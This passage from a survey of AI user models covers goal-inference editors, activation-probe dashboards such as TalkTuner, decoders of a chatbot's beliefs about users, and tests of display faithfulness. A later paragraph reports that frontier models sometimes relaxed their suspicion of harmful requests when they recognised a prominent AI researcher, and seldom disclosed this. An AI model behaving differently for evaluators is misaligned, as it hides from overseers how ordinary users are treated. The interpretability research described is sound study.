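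These differences are large, but the two views also showed different goals. The detailed view showed goals from the full system, while the screenshot view showed goals from the version without intermediate levels or answers to the twelve questions. Better goals could have made the detailed view seem clearer, so the reasoning trace may not account for the whole gain. Two participants preferred the screenshot view because it was simpler or seemed to cover more, and some who preferred the detailed view said it took longer.

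Users of Tempo had to write their own corrections, but a person can reject a goal without knowing what should replace it. One participant said about a wrong entry, "I don't really know what the goal is myself", and wanted the system to generate a few options to choose from.

High ratings may also overstate how well Tempo inferred people's goals. Sapkota and colleagues report that several participants accepted goals they found validating without checking the evidence. They compare this to the Barnum effect, in which people believe a vague personality description is uniquely true of them. Including some goals inferred for another participant would have helped measure this. Some people also changed their behaviour because the software was monitoring them. One blocked WhatsApp, so Tempo's data would have reflected a more disciplined week than usual.

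Participants first saw the inferences after the week ended and edited them in a single session. The study therefore shows that people could use the editor, but not that their corrections made Tempo's later inferences more accurate.

### Confidence that changes over time

General User Models (GUM), which Shaikh and colleagues introduced in 2025, also learns about people from their computer use. *How Systems Treat Intent* (Ram, Kumaran and colleagues, 2026) describes how GUM proposes an interpretation with a confidence estimate, which it revises as it observes more activity. Suppose such a system gives "preparing for a wedding" a confidence of 0.6 after the traveller looks at formal clothes. If she then searches for hymns and sympathy cards, its confidence in that interpretation should fall and its confidence in "preparing for a funeral" should rise. Because the system keeps both interpretations,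 it can return to the first if new evidence favours it.

A confidence estimate would help the traveller decide which entries to check, but its meaning depends on how the system produces it. The robot that displayed "Upper shelf: 95%" calculated that figure from an explicit model of how people steer. Tempo also stores confidence scores for the goals it infers, and a language model adjusts them when it reviews its draft. A score of 0.8 from this process means "right 80% of the time" only if someone has compared the scores with people's actual goals, which is difficult because people may be unsure of their own goals.

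### A graph of a person's day

Jayasiriwardene, Mountford and colleagues (2026), in *Graphing the Everyday*, displayed a different kind of user model, a map of what someone does in a day. Sixteen people described their schedules to a voice assistant that was looking for times when they could take a walk. After each turn, a language model extracted events, places and free time and added them to a knowledge graph, a network in which points represent things and lines represent relationships, such as "the gym comes after work". Participants later inspected the graph alongside the transcript and a written summary.

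They found many mistakes. The graph treated "office" and "workplace" as two different places. One person had said they started studying at 2 pm, yet the graph listed 2 pm to 6 pm as free. The researchers divided the feedback into 221 statements, of which 20 concerned missing information, 20 events in the wrong order, 16 inaccurate times and 12 duplicate entries. These figures count comments, so they do not measure the system's error rate.

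Many of the mistakes arose from how people described their day. Participants mentioned events out of order, and they described large tasks that contained smaller ones, which the system recorded as separate events. One participant explained that coding, a meeting and deployment were all part of a single user study, but the system had treated them as "four independent things". Others left out facts they assumed the assistant knew.

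Even an accurate schedule was a poor guide to what people wanted. The assistant treated a free hour as a sign of willingness to exercise, but some participants rejected a suggested time because they expected to be tired, and one had hoped the assistant would fit the walk into an existing journey home.

Participants were willing to check the graph, and some wanted to edit it during the conversation. Jayasiriwardene and colleagues nevertheless recommend reserving the graph for developers and early adopters. For everyone else, they suggest short spoken checks, such as asking whether the person usually walks to the station around 8 am. These would take less effort than maintaining a graph, but the study did not test whether people catch as many mistakes this way. A spoken check covers only the entry the assistant asks about, so people might not notice omissions they could see in the graph, such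 as a missing dinner.

### Evidence, alternatives and consequences

When an assistant shows an inferred goal without evidence, the user can judge only whether it sounds right. Evidence that explains the inference lets her find the mistake. Tempo's screenshots recorded what had happened, but participants needed the intermediate descriptions to see why the system had connected the screenshots to a goal.

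Some displays also show what an assistant is doing with its interpretation. *Inkitiate* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a digital canvas where people make requests by writing and drawing around documents and images. A user might circle a place in a travel guide and write "what shops are there?" While the agent works, the canvas shows how it has understood the request, which materials it is using and how far it has got. An early prototype, tested with eight people, showed results only at the end. One participant who received pictures of the wrong cat breeds wanted to see the agent's interpretation while it worked so she could interrupt or revise her request.

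| Display | Main content | Evidence | Alternatives | Connection to the assistant's work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OnGoal | Goals from a conversation | Phrases from messages and responses | None | Whether each past response met the goal |
| Tempo's editor | Long-term goals | Activities, actions and screenshots | None | None |
| Graph of the day | Events, places and free time | The transcript, turn by turn | None | A separate view of the instructions behind each reply |
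| Inkitiate | The agent's reading of a request | The materials in use | Suggested answers when the agent asks a question | Progress during the task |

Tempo's designers built separate prototypes that act on the goals it infers. When the first author was looking late at night at a safety-monitoring service for family members, a version without the goals suggested comparing products. Tempo connected the search to the author's wish to stay close to family abroad and identified a competing academic deadline. It suggested setting aside 30 minutes to finish the evaluation and send the parents an update. If an interface showed both the goal and the resulting suggestion, the author could judge whether the connection made sense. The designers illustrated this prototype with the author's data and did not include it in the user study.

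Whether a system should show several possible goals depends on why it is unsure what the user wants. Ram and colleagues distinguish three situations. If the user has no preference about a detail, the system can choose a sensible default and let her change it. If she knows what she wants but hasn't said so, the system can state its interpretation and ask her to confirm it. If she hasn't made up her mind, showing her a few candidates can help her form a preference. The Tempo participant who did not know their own goal was in this last situation, where an empty text box is of little use.

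A short list of candidate goals may omit the person's actual goal, just as the robot's list omitted the third shelf. The options can also influence what the person wants. Ram and colleagues warn that after repeated suggestions, people may mistake the system's ideas for their own. They recommend recording which parts of a goal came from the user and which from the system.

### Correcting the output or the interpretation

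Suppose an assistant infers that the traveller is going to a wedding and drafts a note to her hotel that mentions the celebration. She can correct the output by deleting that sentence, but the assistant may still recommend a gift shop the next day, which she will also have to reject. If she can correct the interpretation by changing "wedding" to "funeral", and the assistant acts on the entry, her correction will carry over to the hotel note, the shopping suggestions and later responses.

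A user's edits to an output are ambiguous evidence about her goal. She may delete a sentence because it is false, too personal or too long. An assistant that tries to learn from the deletion has to infer her reason, and that inference could also be wrong.

Ram and colleagues reviewed 198 papers on AI systems for open-ended work such as writing, coding and design, and found that systems rarely let people correct interpretations in this way. Some systems inferred what users wanted from their behaviour, and others kept a lasting record of users' wishes, but few did both and let people inspect and revise the record. Tempo's editor is the kind of system the review covered, and it offers this rare combination. The finding does not extend to the robot arms, because the review excluded systems for monitoring, analysis and operational control.

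Correcting the output is sometimes better than correcting the user model. If the traveller needs only one note, deleting a sentence is quicker than finding and editing a stored goal. The output may also be wrong even when the interpretation is right. One participant in the study of daily schedules noticed that the assistant's instructions captured the context better than its replies did, a problem that editing the user model would not have fixed.

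A corrected interpretation can also become outdated. Tempo changes an entry that the user has edited only if the user asks it to, which protects corrections but also keeps them after they are out of date. Sapkota and colleagues suggest that future systems ask people to revisit a goal when their recent behaviour no longer fits it.

A system also needs to determine whether the person has adopted a goal it inferred. *Goals as a Representational Layer for Human–AI Collaboration* (Molinaro, Tankelevitch and colleagues, 2026) proposes treating inferred goals as provisional until the person endorses them. It cites a study in which people were more likely to act on goals they had set themselves than on AI-generated goals that were equally relevant and better worded. A system that treats every inferred goal as settled could therefore plan around goals the person has little intention of pursuing.

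Even when a person endorses a goal, the system may not know how firmly she holds it. Ram and colleagues found that almost no system distinguishes a tentative wish from a commitment. For example, an assistant could be 95% sure that a traveller is considering a later return flight when she hasn't decided to take one. Horvitz's rule favours acting when the probability is high, but the 95% here is the probability that she is considering the change, not that she has decided on it. The assistant could reasonably show her later flights, but it shouldn't buy one.

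### Goals and plans

A displayed goal tells the person what the system thinks she wants, while a displayed plan tells her how it intends to get there. Molinaro and colleagues separate the two by describing each goal through seven questions. The traveller's entry might look like this:

- **What:** attend a funeral in Lisbon
- **Who:** the traveller
- **Who else:** her brother, who is meeting her at the airport
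- **When:** arrive by noon on Friday
- **Where:** the booking site, her calendar and her messages
- **Why:** to support her family
- **How:** fly on Friday morning and stay for two nights

The answer to "why" links the entry to a broader goal, and the answer to "how" links it to smaller goals or steps. One step can serve several goals, so the entries form a network. The assistant can also use blank answers to decide what to ask. If "when" is empty, it should ask about the deadline before it compares flights.

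Molinaro and colleagues propose this structure but have not tested it with users. They acknowledge that documents and messages record what someone has already done, so a system could explain a person's past work accurately and still misjudge what she wants next. They focus on the workplace, where a detailed record of employees' goals could also be used for surveillance, so they argue that managers and colleagues should not automatically see every goal.

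Plan displays are useful when the goal is clear but the agent makes a mistake. *PLOVER* (Venkatesan, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an analyst who asks an agent to copy figures from a spreadsheet and a report into an online form. The agent types a number into the wrong field. A goal display would read "complete the form" throughout, which would be accurate but wouldn't help the analyst fix the mistake. PLOVER, a system for agents that operate a computer's mouse and keyboard, shows the planned steps and keeps them visible as they change. The user can edit the remaining steps, write an instruction or mark the right place on a screenshot, and the agent continues without repeating finished work.

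To see how many failures this could repair, the researchers first let the agent attempt 38 difficult tasks alone. It did not fully succeed at 26. When they reran those tasks with expert guidance, averaging about two interventions per task, 17 succeeded completely and 6 partially. Some of the tasks might have gone better on a second attempt without help, and experts may notice what has gone wrong faster than ordinary users.

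A plan can look right even when the assistant has inferred the wrong goal. "Fly to Lisbon on Friday, stay near the church, return on Sunday" suits both a wedding and a funeral, so a traveller going to a funeral could approve every step without discovering that the assistant has assumed a wedding. The mistake starts to matter when the plan has to change. If the Friday flight is full, the assistant may book a Saturday morning flight that arrives in time for an evening wedding but too late for the funeral.

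## Can a chatbot's hidden model of its user be read and shown?

OnGoal uses a separate language model to list a user's goals, so the chatbot that answers the user may not act on that list. The chatbot's own activations are a better place to look for a user model, because they produce its answers. Language models often give convincing but false explanations of their output, so asking the chatbot what it has assumed would be easier but unreliable.

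*Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* presents TalkTuner, a prototype that reads four attributes of the user from a chatbot's activations and displays them beside the conversation. Chen, Wu and colleagues needed access to the activations, so they built it on LLaMa2Chat-13B, an open model that Meta released in 2023.

### Conversations with invented users

Chen, Wu and colleagues found no suitable collection of real conversations with users whose attributes they knew, so they had GPT-3.5 and LLaMa2Chat write both sides. One prompt asked for a conversation between an assistant and a male user, and told the model to make sure that the conversation reflected his gender. The resulting 13,900 conversations had an average of 7.5 turns and covered these groups:

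- **Age:** child (under 13), adolescent (13 to 17), adult (18 to 64) and older adult (over 64)
- **Gender:** male and female
- **Education:** some schooling, high school, and college and beyond
- **Socioeconomic status:** lower, middle and upper

The researchers then had GPT-4 guess each invented user's attributes. Its guesses matched the intended label in 88% of conversations for age, 93% for gender and 95% for socioeconomic status. Most disagreements about age were between neighbouring groups. GPT-4 could rarely judge education unless the user had mentioned it, so there is no figure for education.

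GPT-4 also checked for attributes that the prompts had not specified. For example, if most users who discussed luxury cars were men, a gender probe might learn to detect luxury cars. GPT-4 found few such cases, but this check has a weakness. A model prompted to make a user's gender obvious may write a stereotype, and GPT-4 may recognise the gender because it has learned the same stereotype.

The researchers originally included non-binary users. They removed the category because the conversations and the resulting probes confused gender identity with sexual orientation.

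### Reading an attribute

At each layer, LLaMa2Chat represents every token, which is a word or part of a word, as 5,120 numbers. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

p(x) = σ(⟨x, θ⟩), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here x is the list of activations, θ is the list of weights, and ⟨x, θ⟩ is the weighted sum. Suppose there were only three activations, 2, −1 and 0.5, and the probe for upper socioeconomic status had weights 0.8, 0.3 and −0.4. The weighted sum would be 1.6 − 0.3 − 0.2 = 1.1, and the probe would give a probability of 0.75 that the user belongs to the upper group.

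Training adjusts the weights so that the probability is high for conversations with users in that group and low for other conversations. Each group has its own probe, so the probabilities for one attribute don't have to add up to 1. For example, the male and female probes can both give a low probability, or both a high one.

The researchers also had to choose which token's activations to read. After the user's last message, they added the start of a reply, such as "I think the age of this user is", and read the activations at its final token. The network is about to output an age at that point, so information about age should be easy to find there. But the added words may cause the network to infer an age that it would not have used in its ordinary answer.

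Chen, Wu and colleagues trained the probes on 80% of the conversations and tested them on the other 20%. At the best layer for each attribute, the reading probes were right 94% to 98% of the time. Accuracy generally rose in deeper layers, which the researchers took as a sign that the probes were not simply detecting the words of the conversation. Comparing the probes with a classifier given only the text would test this more directly.

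### Changing an attribute

A probe's weights also give a direction in which to push the activations. To steer the chatbot, the researchers added a vector to them:

new activations = x + N × v

The vector v has one number for each activation, and N sets the strength of the change. In the example with three activations, adding the probe's weights once changes the activations to 2.8, −0.7 and 0.1. The weighted sum rises to 1.99 and the probability of upper status to 0.88. If the network's later layers use the same direction, the chatbot's answer changes. With stronger steering towards upper status, LLaMa2Chat recommended more expensive cars and New York apartments.

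The best vector for reading an attribute was not the best one for changing it, so Chen, Wu and colleagues trained a second set, called control probes. They trained these on the activations at the end of the user's last message, without the added words about age or gender. At that point the network has to prepare a response to whatever the user has asked, and the researchers suggest that the variety of these requests made the control probes better at steering.

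To test both sets, they took each attribute and wrote 30 questions whose answers might depend on it, such as "How should I style my hair for a formal event?" They generated two answers to each question, steering the chatbot towards opposite groups, such as female and male. They then asked GPT-4 to match each answer to its group. They applied the steering in ten of the network's layers, with N set to 8.

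| | Age | Gender | Education | Socioeconomic status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of reading probes | 98% | 94% | 96% | 97% |
| Accuracy of control probes | 96% | 91% | 93% | 95% |
| Successful changes with reading probes | 27 of 30 | 24 of 30 | 26 of 30 | 28 of 30 |
| Successful changes with control probes | 30 of 30 | 28 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 29 of 30 |

Guessing would have matched the answers correctly about half the time, so both sets of vectors clearly influenced the chatbot. But the researchers chose questions that were likely to show an effect. The success rates therefore don't measure how often a user's age or gender affects the answers to ordinary questions.

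### The dashboard

TalkTuner places the dashboard to the left of the chat. Each of the four attributes starts as "unknown" and has a bar with a percentage for the system's confidence, which changes as the conversation continues. To avoid overwhelming users, the dashboard shows only the most probable group for each attribute, but users can click to see the others.

A user who disagrees with an entry can pin it by using the arrows beside the bar to set a group to 100% or 0%. TalkTuner then steers the activations and generates a new answer. A man who has received suggestions for dresses can pin "male" and see what the chatbot suggests instead. Labels show which attributes he has pinned and when an answer has changed, and he can remove the pin at any time.

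### What 19 people found

Chen, Wu and colleagues recruited 11 women and 8 men. All 19 had used chatbots before, and most had a background in science or technology. Participants asked the chatbot for advice on an outfit for a friend's birthday party, a travel itinerary and an exercise plan. They used an ordinary chat window for one task, the dashboard without controls for another, and the full dashboard for the third. The researchers randomised the order of the tasks and asked participants to think aloud.

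After six turns, the dashboard was right about age, gender and education 78% of the time on average. The researchers did not ask about socioeconomic status, so they could not check it. Eight participants were surprised that the chatbot had a user model or by how accurate it was.

The 78% is less impressive than it sounds because the participants were so alike. All had at least a college degree, and at least 17 were adults under 65. A dashboard that always displayed "adult, female, college and beyond" would have been right at least 82% of the time. We would need a more varied group to learn how well the probes work on real conversations.

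Across all turns, the dashboard was right 70.4% of the time for men and 58.6% for women. The size of this gap is uncertain because there were so few participants, but some women also expressed frustration in the interviews. One said she was a little offended by "how it feels to not be understood".

The dashboard was sometimes useful even when it was wrong about the user. One man kept receiving suggestions for feminine clothing and saw that the dashboard had classified him as female. This matched the chatbot's behaviour and gave him a likely explanation for the suggestions. The researchers saw this several times.

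Nearly half of the participants used the controls to uncover biased answers. One had asked for a ten-day Maldives itinerary, and when he moved socioeconomic status towards "low", the chatbot shortened the trip to eight days. The researchers had not expected this kind of bias. Others received shorter answers after changing their education or status. Three people got more detailed answers with gender set to male, and one woman asked, "why didn't you recommend hiking when I said I was a girl?" These examples compare individual answers, and chatbots often answer the same question differently each time, so they are better treated as reasons to run a larger test than as measurements of bias.

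Participants did not always want the chatbot to ignore gender. The man who was offered dresses would have welcomed a stereotypical answer based on his actual gender. Chen, Wu and colleagues conclude that giving users like him control over the system's behaviour may be better than automatically removing all bias.

Ten participants linked their trust in the chatbot to the accuracy of the user model. Trust rose when the dashboard was right about them. The controls also raised trust because people could correct mistakes, but discovering stereotypes often lowered it. A woman who got better answers after pinning "male" said it made her sad that the best settings did not match her own profile.

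Five participants were uncomfortable seeing the chatbot's inferences about them, and seven worried about privacy, including the use of their details for targeted advertising. One pointed out that someone of low socioeconomic status might not enjoy having to select "low" by hand. Even so, participants strongly wanted to see the user model (6.11 on a seven-point scale) and to use the controls (6.00). Five said without prompting that they preferred the controls to writing long descriptions of themselves.

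Chen, Wu and colleagues call TalkTuner a design probe, a working prototype for gathering reactions and ideas. They acknowledge that they studied one language model, trained the probes on synthetic conversations, and tested the dashboard on a small and highly educated group. Their steering also treats the four attributes as independent, but a change intended to affect only education might also affect the chatbot's internal estimate of the user's socioeconomic status.

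### Attributes of users and attributes of words

In a lecture on this work, Viégas (2024) asked whether the probes capture attributes of users or only of their words. In her example, the message "I own a Rolls-Royce car!" leads the probe to classify the user as wealthy. The network may represent the writer as rich, or the probe may have picked up an association between "Rolls-Royce" and wealth. In the second case, a mechanic who writes about a customer's Rolls-Royce could also be classified as wealthy.

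One way to find out what a reading depends on is to change a single feature of a message and see how the reading changes. *What gives you away*, an online post, describes doing this with hundreds of pairs of messages and the small model Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. One emoji changed the gender reading more than any other edit. A dashboard could use the same method to show the evidence for its readings. A user who saw "female, mainly because of one emoji" would have a better reason to doubt the reading than one who saw only a percentage.

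*Linear socio-demographic representations emerge in Large Language Models from indirect cues* (2025) reports that language models form readable representations of users' demographics even when users don't state them. Viégas and Wattenberg brought TalkTuner to a 2025 workshop on AI interpretability. Weaver reported in *Inside the Black Box* (2025) that participants worried some probes reflect stereotypes more than insight. One proposal from the workshop was to use real conversations as well as synthetic ones.

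### A decoder that answers questions

TalkTuner's probes can read only the four attributes they were trained on. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users*, replaced the probes with a decoder, a second language model that takes in the chatbot's activations and answers questions about them, such as "What does the model think the user's nationality is?" The work comes from Transluce, a non-profit research organisation, and uses Meta's Llama 3.1 models with 8 billion and 70 billion weights.

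Choi and colleagues first needed to know what the chatbot had assumed about a user, which may differ from the truth. They inferred this assumption, which they call the chatbot's revealed belief, from its answers to follow-up questions. For example, if a user asks where to renew a driver's licence and the chatbot names an office in Tokyo, it has treated the user as living in Japan. To measure revealed beliefs, they generated several answers and used another language model, GPT-4.1-mini, to identify which attribute each answer assumed.

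They then trained the decoder in three steps:

1. **Write the examples.** They drew up 80 attributes with 3 to 20 possible values each. For each value, they generated background instructions that revealed it to the chatbot, such as "The user is a mother of 2 children", and questions whose answers should depend on it.
2. **Keep the examples that affect the answer.** They kept an example only if the chatbot's answer reflected the intended value, and did so more strongly than without the instruction. The second condition matters because the chatbot has defaults. It tends to assume that users live in the United States, so an American answer may have nothing to do with the instruction.
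3. **Train on questions and answers.** Two other language models wrote questions and answers about the user for the remaining examples. The decoder, which started as a copy of the chatbot, learned to give those answers from the chatbot's activations.

The decoder received activations only from the user's question, not from the instruction, so it could not directly read the sentence that revealed the attribute.

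About 20% of the examples for the smaller model and 26% for the larger one passed the second step. Some of the rest were probably badly written, but in others the chatbot may have had the information and not used it. The decoder therefore learned mainly from cases where an attribute clearly affected the answer, and in real conversations the effect is often less clear.

### What the decoder got right and wrong

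Choi and colleagues left some attributes, including gender, age group and religion, out of the training data to test whether the decoder could still answer questions about them. The decoder often worked as well as or better than asking the chatbot an open question, such as "What gender do you think I am?" The main exception was a set of synthetic self-descriptions that hinted at a person's country, occupation or religion, where asking the chatbot worked better. Asking the chatbot multiple-choice questions also worked well in many of the tests.

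Linear probes trained on the same data as the decoder generalized poorly to conversations in other formats. The comparison was uneven because the probes received activations from only five tokens and the decoder received many more.

To test real conversations, they used PRISM, a collection in which people chat with language models and report their own demographic details. It was hard to tell what the chatbot had assumed about these users. When they asked Llama to write a story about the user, the main character was almost always female, whatever the earlier conversation contained. They found only two requests that avoided a strong default, one for an imaginary Wikipedia profile and one for an obituary, and these worked only for gender and only with the smaller model. They kept the conversations in which Llama gave the user the same gender in both replies.

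On these conversations, the decoder identified the user's actual gender 61% of the time, compared with 56% for asking the chatbot directly. It matched the chatbot's assumption about the user's gender 73% of the time, more often than a linear probe trained on users' actual genders, a common way of looking for a user model. If a woman's writing led the chatbot to treat her as a man, a decoder that displayed "male" would help her find the mistake, which a probe that correctly displayed "female" would hide.

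With the larger model, the decoder identified users' actual gender only 47% of the time, about as often as a random choice between male and female would. Asking the model directly gave the correct answer 26% of the time with open questions and 6% with multiple choice. These low scores suggest that the model was avoiding the question rather than guessing badly, though Choi and colleagues don't establish this. They suspect that asking directly may become less reliable as models improve.

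Choi and colleagues also used the decoder for steering. They adjusted the chatbot's activations until the decoder gave a new answer, such as "Lebanon" instead of "Switzerland", then checked whether the chatbot's answers had changed too. The result depended on which layers the decoder could read:

- A decoder that read every layer changed the chatbot's behaviour in most cases. Its own answer switched almost immediately, while the chatbot's answers changed more gradually.
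- A decoder that read only a middle layer was about equally good at identifying attributes, but steering with it had much less effect. It reported the new value while the chatbot largely went on using the old one.

A dashboard built on the middle-layer decoder could accept a user's correction and display "Lebanon" while the chatbot still gave her advice for Switzerland. The display would not reveal this failure, so a designer would have to test the chatbot's answers after each kind of edit. The decoder's readings matched the chatbot's behaviour more closely when the researchers changed selected neurons instead.

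Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025) extended the approach in *Predictive Concept Decoders* by training an assistant to predict a model's behaviour from its activations. This assistant, too, can report on the user's attributes.

### From attributes to goals

A decoder could in principle report goals as well. TalkTuner needed between 2,400 and 4,500 conversations for each attribute, and nobody could collect that many for every purpose a user might have. A decoder doesn't need a new training set for each question. In the flight search example, someone could ask the decoder "Why does the model think the user is going to Lisbon?" and get the answer "for a funeral", even if the designers had never thought of funerals.

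Choi and colleagues tested attributes such as gender, country and occupation, so we don't know how well their decoder would identify goals. Its readings of goals would also be harder to check. Users can supply the correct value of an attribute such as age, but they may change their goal during the conversation or not have settled on one. Researchers could adapt the method of follow-up questions. If the traveller asks what to write in a card, congratulations would suggest that the chatbot has assumed a wedding, and condolences would suggest that it has assumed a funeral. Researchers would need many such questions to cover the range of goals people bring to a chatbot.

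A decoder can also draw its own conclusions, because it is a language model. If the activations contain traces of "dark suit" and "Friday", the decoder may answer "a funeral" even though the chatbot has made no assumption about the event. A linear probe is less flexible, but it only computes a weighted sum, so it is less able to add inferences of its own. The wording of the question can also influence the decoder. If asked "Whose wedding is the user attending?", it may answer with a name even if the activations contain no sign of a wedding.

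Open-ended questions also make the display harder to design. TalkTuner can show 80% for one group and let the user pin another, but an answer such as "She wants to support her family" has no obvious percentage or opposite. The decoder could choose from a list of goals instead, which would restore the percentages, but the list could leave out the right goal. Edits would also take more work. TalkTuner adds a ready-made vector, whereas Choi and colleagues generated ten questions and answers for each change and then adjusted the activations in 20 steps.

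A sentence about a user is easier to trace to its source when the user model is explicit. In the online studies for *From Weights to Words* (2026), people chose between films or between answers to dilemmas, and the system proposed inferences such as "You value Tradition Adherence", which they could keep or remove. The system calculated these inferences from a preference model with named dimensions, so its developers could trace each one to a number in the model. A sentence that a decoder writes about a chatbot's activations may not correspond to any single number.

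Goals can also be more sensitive than attributes. Viégas and Wattenberg note that a user's mental state may matter in some contexts, and suggest judging possible entries by an old test for speech: "Is it true? Is it necessary? Is it kind?" An entry such as "wants reassurance about her marriage" could be true but unwelcome to someone who had asked for help with an email.

### Later displays of a chatbot's activations

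More recent user studies of displays based on activations have covered the chatbot's own traits. *Neural Transparency* (Karny, 2025) tested an interface for people who design a chatbot by writing its instructions. The interface predicts the chatbot's personality from the activations that the instructions produce and shows it as a circular diagram. Participants misjudged 11 of 15 traits, so they had something to learn from the diagram. Those who saw it trusted the system more, but higher trust isn't evidence that they judged the chatbot more accurately.

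*Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration* (Karny and Baez, 2026) measured that more directly, with 246 people and two versions of a display of six traits, one fixed and one that changed as the conversation continued. Both versions improved people's ability to anticipate and evaluate the chatbot's behaviour by about a third of a standard deviation, and reduced their overconfidence in their predictions. This is good evidence that ordinary users can learn something from a chatbot's activations. The result may not apply to a display of the user model, where people would be checking claims about themselves and might object to what they see.

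*Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity* (2026) finds that the main users of interfaces of this kind have so far been auditors and safety researchers. Circuit Tracer, for example, draws a network's internal steps as a graph and lets researchers edit activations to see how the output changes. An auditor could use such a tool to investigate why a chatbot plans shorter trips for poorer users, but a traveller who wants to change "wedding" to "funeral" in the chatbot's model of them would need something much simpler.

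## Does the display show what the system acts on?

A display is faithful if it shows what the system acts on, and this depends largely on where its content comes from. A robot's screen can show the same belief that guides its arm. A chatbot dashboard such as TalkTuner has to extract its content from unlabelled activations. A goal list like OnGoal's comes from a second model, which produces a separate estimate of the user's goals.

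| Source of the content | Example | How the display could mislead | Test that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A variable or text that the system uses | A robot's belief about which shelf a person wants | The entry has little effect on the system's behaviour, or the wrong effect | Change the entry, keep everything else the same, and compare the behaviour |
| A reading of the system's activations | A probe for the user's age | The reading reflects the wording of the conversation, or information that the network doesn't use | Compare the probe with a classifier that sees only the text, then change the activations and compare the answers |
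| A separate model's guess | A list of goals written by another language model | The guess is right about the user, but the system acts on something else | Replace the system and see whether the display changes |

### When the system uses the displayed entry

The strongest case for calling a display faithful is a robot that shows "Upper shelf: 95%" and moves towards that shelf because of the number. Even then, changing the number may not change the movement. Brooks and Szafir's robot began to help once an object's probability passed 50%, and its share of control was fixed. If a user lowered the figure from 95% to 60% on a robot like that, it would move the same way. A designer can find out where the number affects movement by replaying recorded joystick input with different probabilities.

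A user's correction will also disappear at the next step if the robot recalculates its belief from the whole history of inputs.

In systems built on language models, the nearest equivalent to the robot's belief is a written profile that the system reads before it acts. In *Reproducing Transparent and Scrutable Recommendations*, Mamie and van den Bergh (2026) tested a recommender of this kind, which Ramos and colleagues had introduced in 2024. One language model summarises a user's past reviews of films and television series. A second predicts the user's rating of an item, from 1 to 5, using this profile, the item's title and, in some versions, its description. The second model has no other information about the user, so a screen showing the profile would show the whole user model.

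The replication confirmed that the recommender predicts ratings about as well as conventional methods. Mamie and van den Bergh then replaced a profile that favoured romantic comedies with one that favoured crime and mystery thrillers, and had the system predict ratings for 330 items, split equally among romance, action and crime. The average predicted rating rose by 0.07 points, but the rise did not differ significantly between genres. Crime items moved up about four places on average, which could easily be chance, and their share of the top 50 went from 28% to 30%.

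The system had learned something close to this:

predicted rating = how generously this user rates + how much people like this item

Suppose the system predicts a rating of 3.9 for a crime film and 4.1 for a romance. If the edit adds 0.1 to the user's generosity, the predictions become 4.0 and 4.2, and the romance still comes first. In a test with 25 profiles and 24 items, the profile accounted for 48.5% of the variation in predicted ratings and the item for 35.5%. Only 16.1% depended on the combination of the two, which would include any matching of items to a person's taste.

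Mamie and van den Bergh blame the training rather than the written profile. Every example paired a user with something she had chosen to review, so the training data contained no mismatches and did little to teach the system which items suited which users. When it had to rank an item that a user had liked among 99 that she had never interacted with, it did no better than chance and worse than a simple list of the most popular items. They suggest training the recommender to rank items rather than predict ratings.

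Editing the profile changes this recommender's predictions, so it passes a crude test of faithfulness. But someone who replaces "romantic comedies" with "crime thrillers" wants different films, not slightly higher scores for the same ones. A proper test has to check that the system's behaviour changes in the way the new entry implies.

### Inferences that the chatbot doesn't state

If a chatbot keeps no written profile of its user, the simplest display would repeat what the chatbot writes about the user in its answers or in any reasoning before them. This display would miss inferences that affect the answer but never appear in the text.

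*User Awareness in Frontier Models* (Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2026) studied how leading models respond when they recognise the user. Some programs that run AI assistants, such as Claude Code, put the user's email address into the model's input, and models can identify some authors from their writing style alone. When the inferred user was a well-known AI researcher or belonged to certain AI organisations, models including Claude Sonnet 5 sometimes reported less confidence about their own behaviour and were sometimes less suspicious of potentially harmful requests. The effects varied between models and between individuals.

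The models rarely mention this awareness, according to a summary of the study in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (Holmov, Huang and colleagues, 2026). A display built from the chatbot's own statements would therefore usually omit it. Researchers can detect the effect without access to activations by sending the same request under different email addresses and comparing the answers. A prominent researcher who tests only from their own account may see behaviour that ordinary users don't.

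Unstated inferences can harm users who are not famous. Choi and colleagues give the example of an assistant that infers a user is paranoid and then reinforces her unfounded fears. She would see the assistant agreeing with her, but not the inference behind it.

### Could the wording alone explain a probe's readings?

TalkTuner's reading probes identified the attributes of invented users with 94% to 98% accuracy, but the wording of the conversations alone might have revealed those attributes. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, tested this with a classifier that used no language model, only counts of words, word pairs and short character sequences, with less weight on common ones. It did about as well as the probes on TalkTuner's own data.

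| Attribute | TalkTuner's reading probes | Text classifier, whole conversation | Text classifier, user's messages only | Text classifier, trained on GPT-3.5's conversations and tested on LLaMa2Chat's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 98% | 98% | 98% | 88% |
| Gender | 94% | 92% | 91% | 76% |
| Education | 96% | 97% | 98% | No data |
| Socioeconomic status | 97% | 96% | 95% | 90% |

For each of the four attributes, the reading probe's accuracy fell within the 95% confidence interval for the classifier's accuracy on whole conversations. The control probes, which TalkTuner uses for steering, scored slightly lower than the classifier on every attribute.

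Garg interprets the lower figures in the last column as a sign that the classifier had partly learned GPT-3.5's writing style instead of the attributes. For gender, another plausible explanation is that LLaMa2Chat's conversations give fewer clues, since even a classifier both trained and tested on them reached only 77%. Garg doesn't report results for TalkTuner's probes on this harder test, so we don't know whether they would beat the classifier.

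To interpret a probe's score, Garg compares it with two reference points. The floor is the score that simple features of the input can achieve, such as word counts. The ceiling is the best possible score from everything the network received. The headroom is the gap between them, and a probe can show that the network adds something to the simple features only by scoring within that gap:

share of headroom = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

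Researchers usually can't measure the ceiling for a language model, so Garg sets it to 1, a perfect score. One earlier study trained probes to read the locations of places from the activations of Llama 2 models. Character sequences in the place names explained 61% of the variation in location, and the probe for the largest model explained 91%. The probe recovered 30 of the remaining 39 percentage points, or 77% of the headroom. Garg reached a similar conclusion about probes for whether a statement is true. Probes trained on comparisons between numbers correctly classified 97% of Spanish–English translations, while a text classifier trained the same way did no better than chance.

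On TalkTuner's data, the headroom is only 0.02 to 0.08, so a one-percentage-point change in a probe's accuracy shifts its share of the headroom by 12 to 50 percentage points. The calculation therefore provides little evidence about whether the network adds anything.

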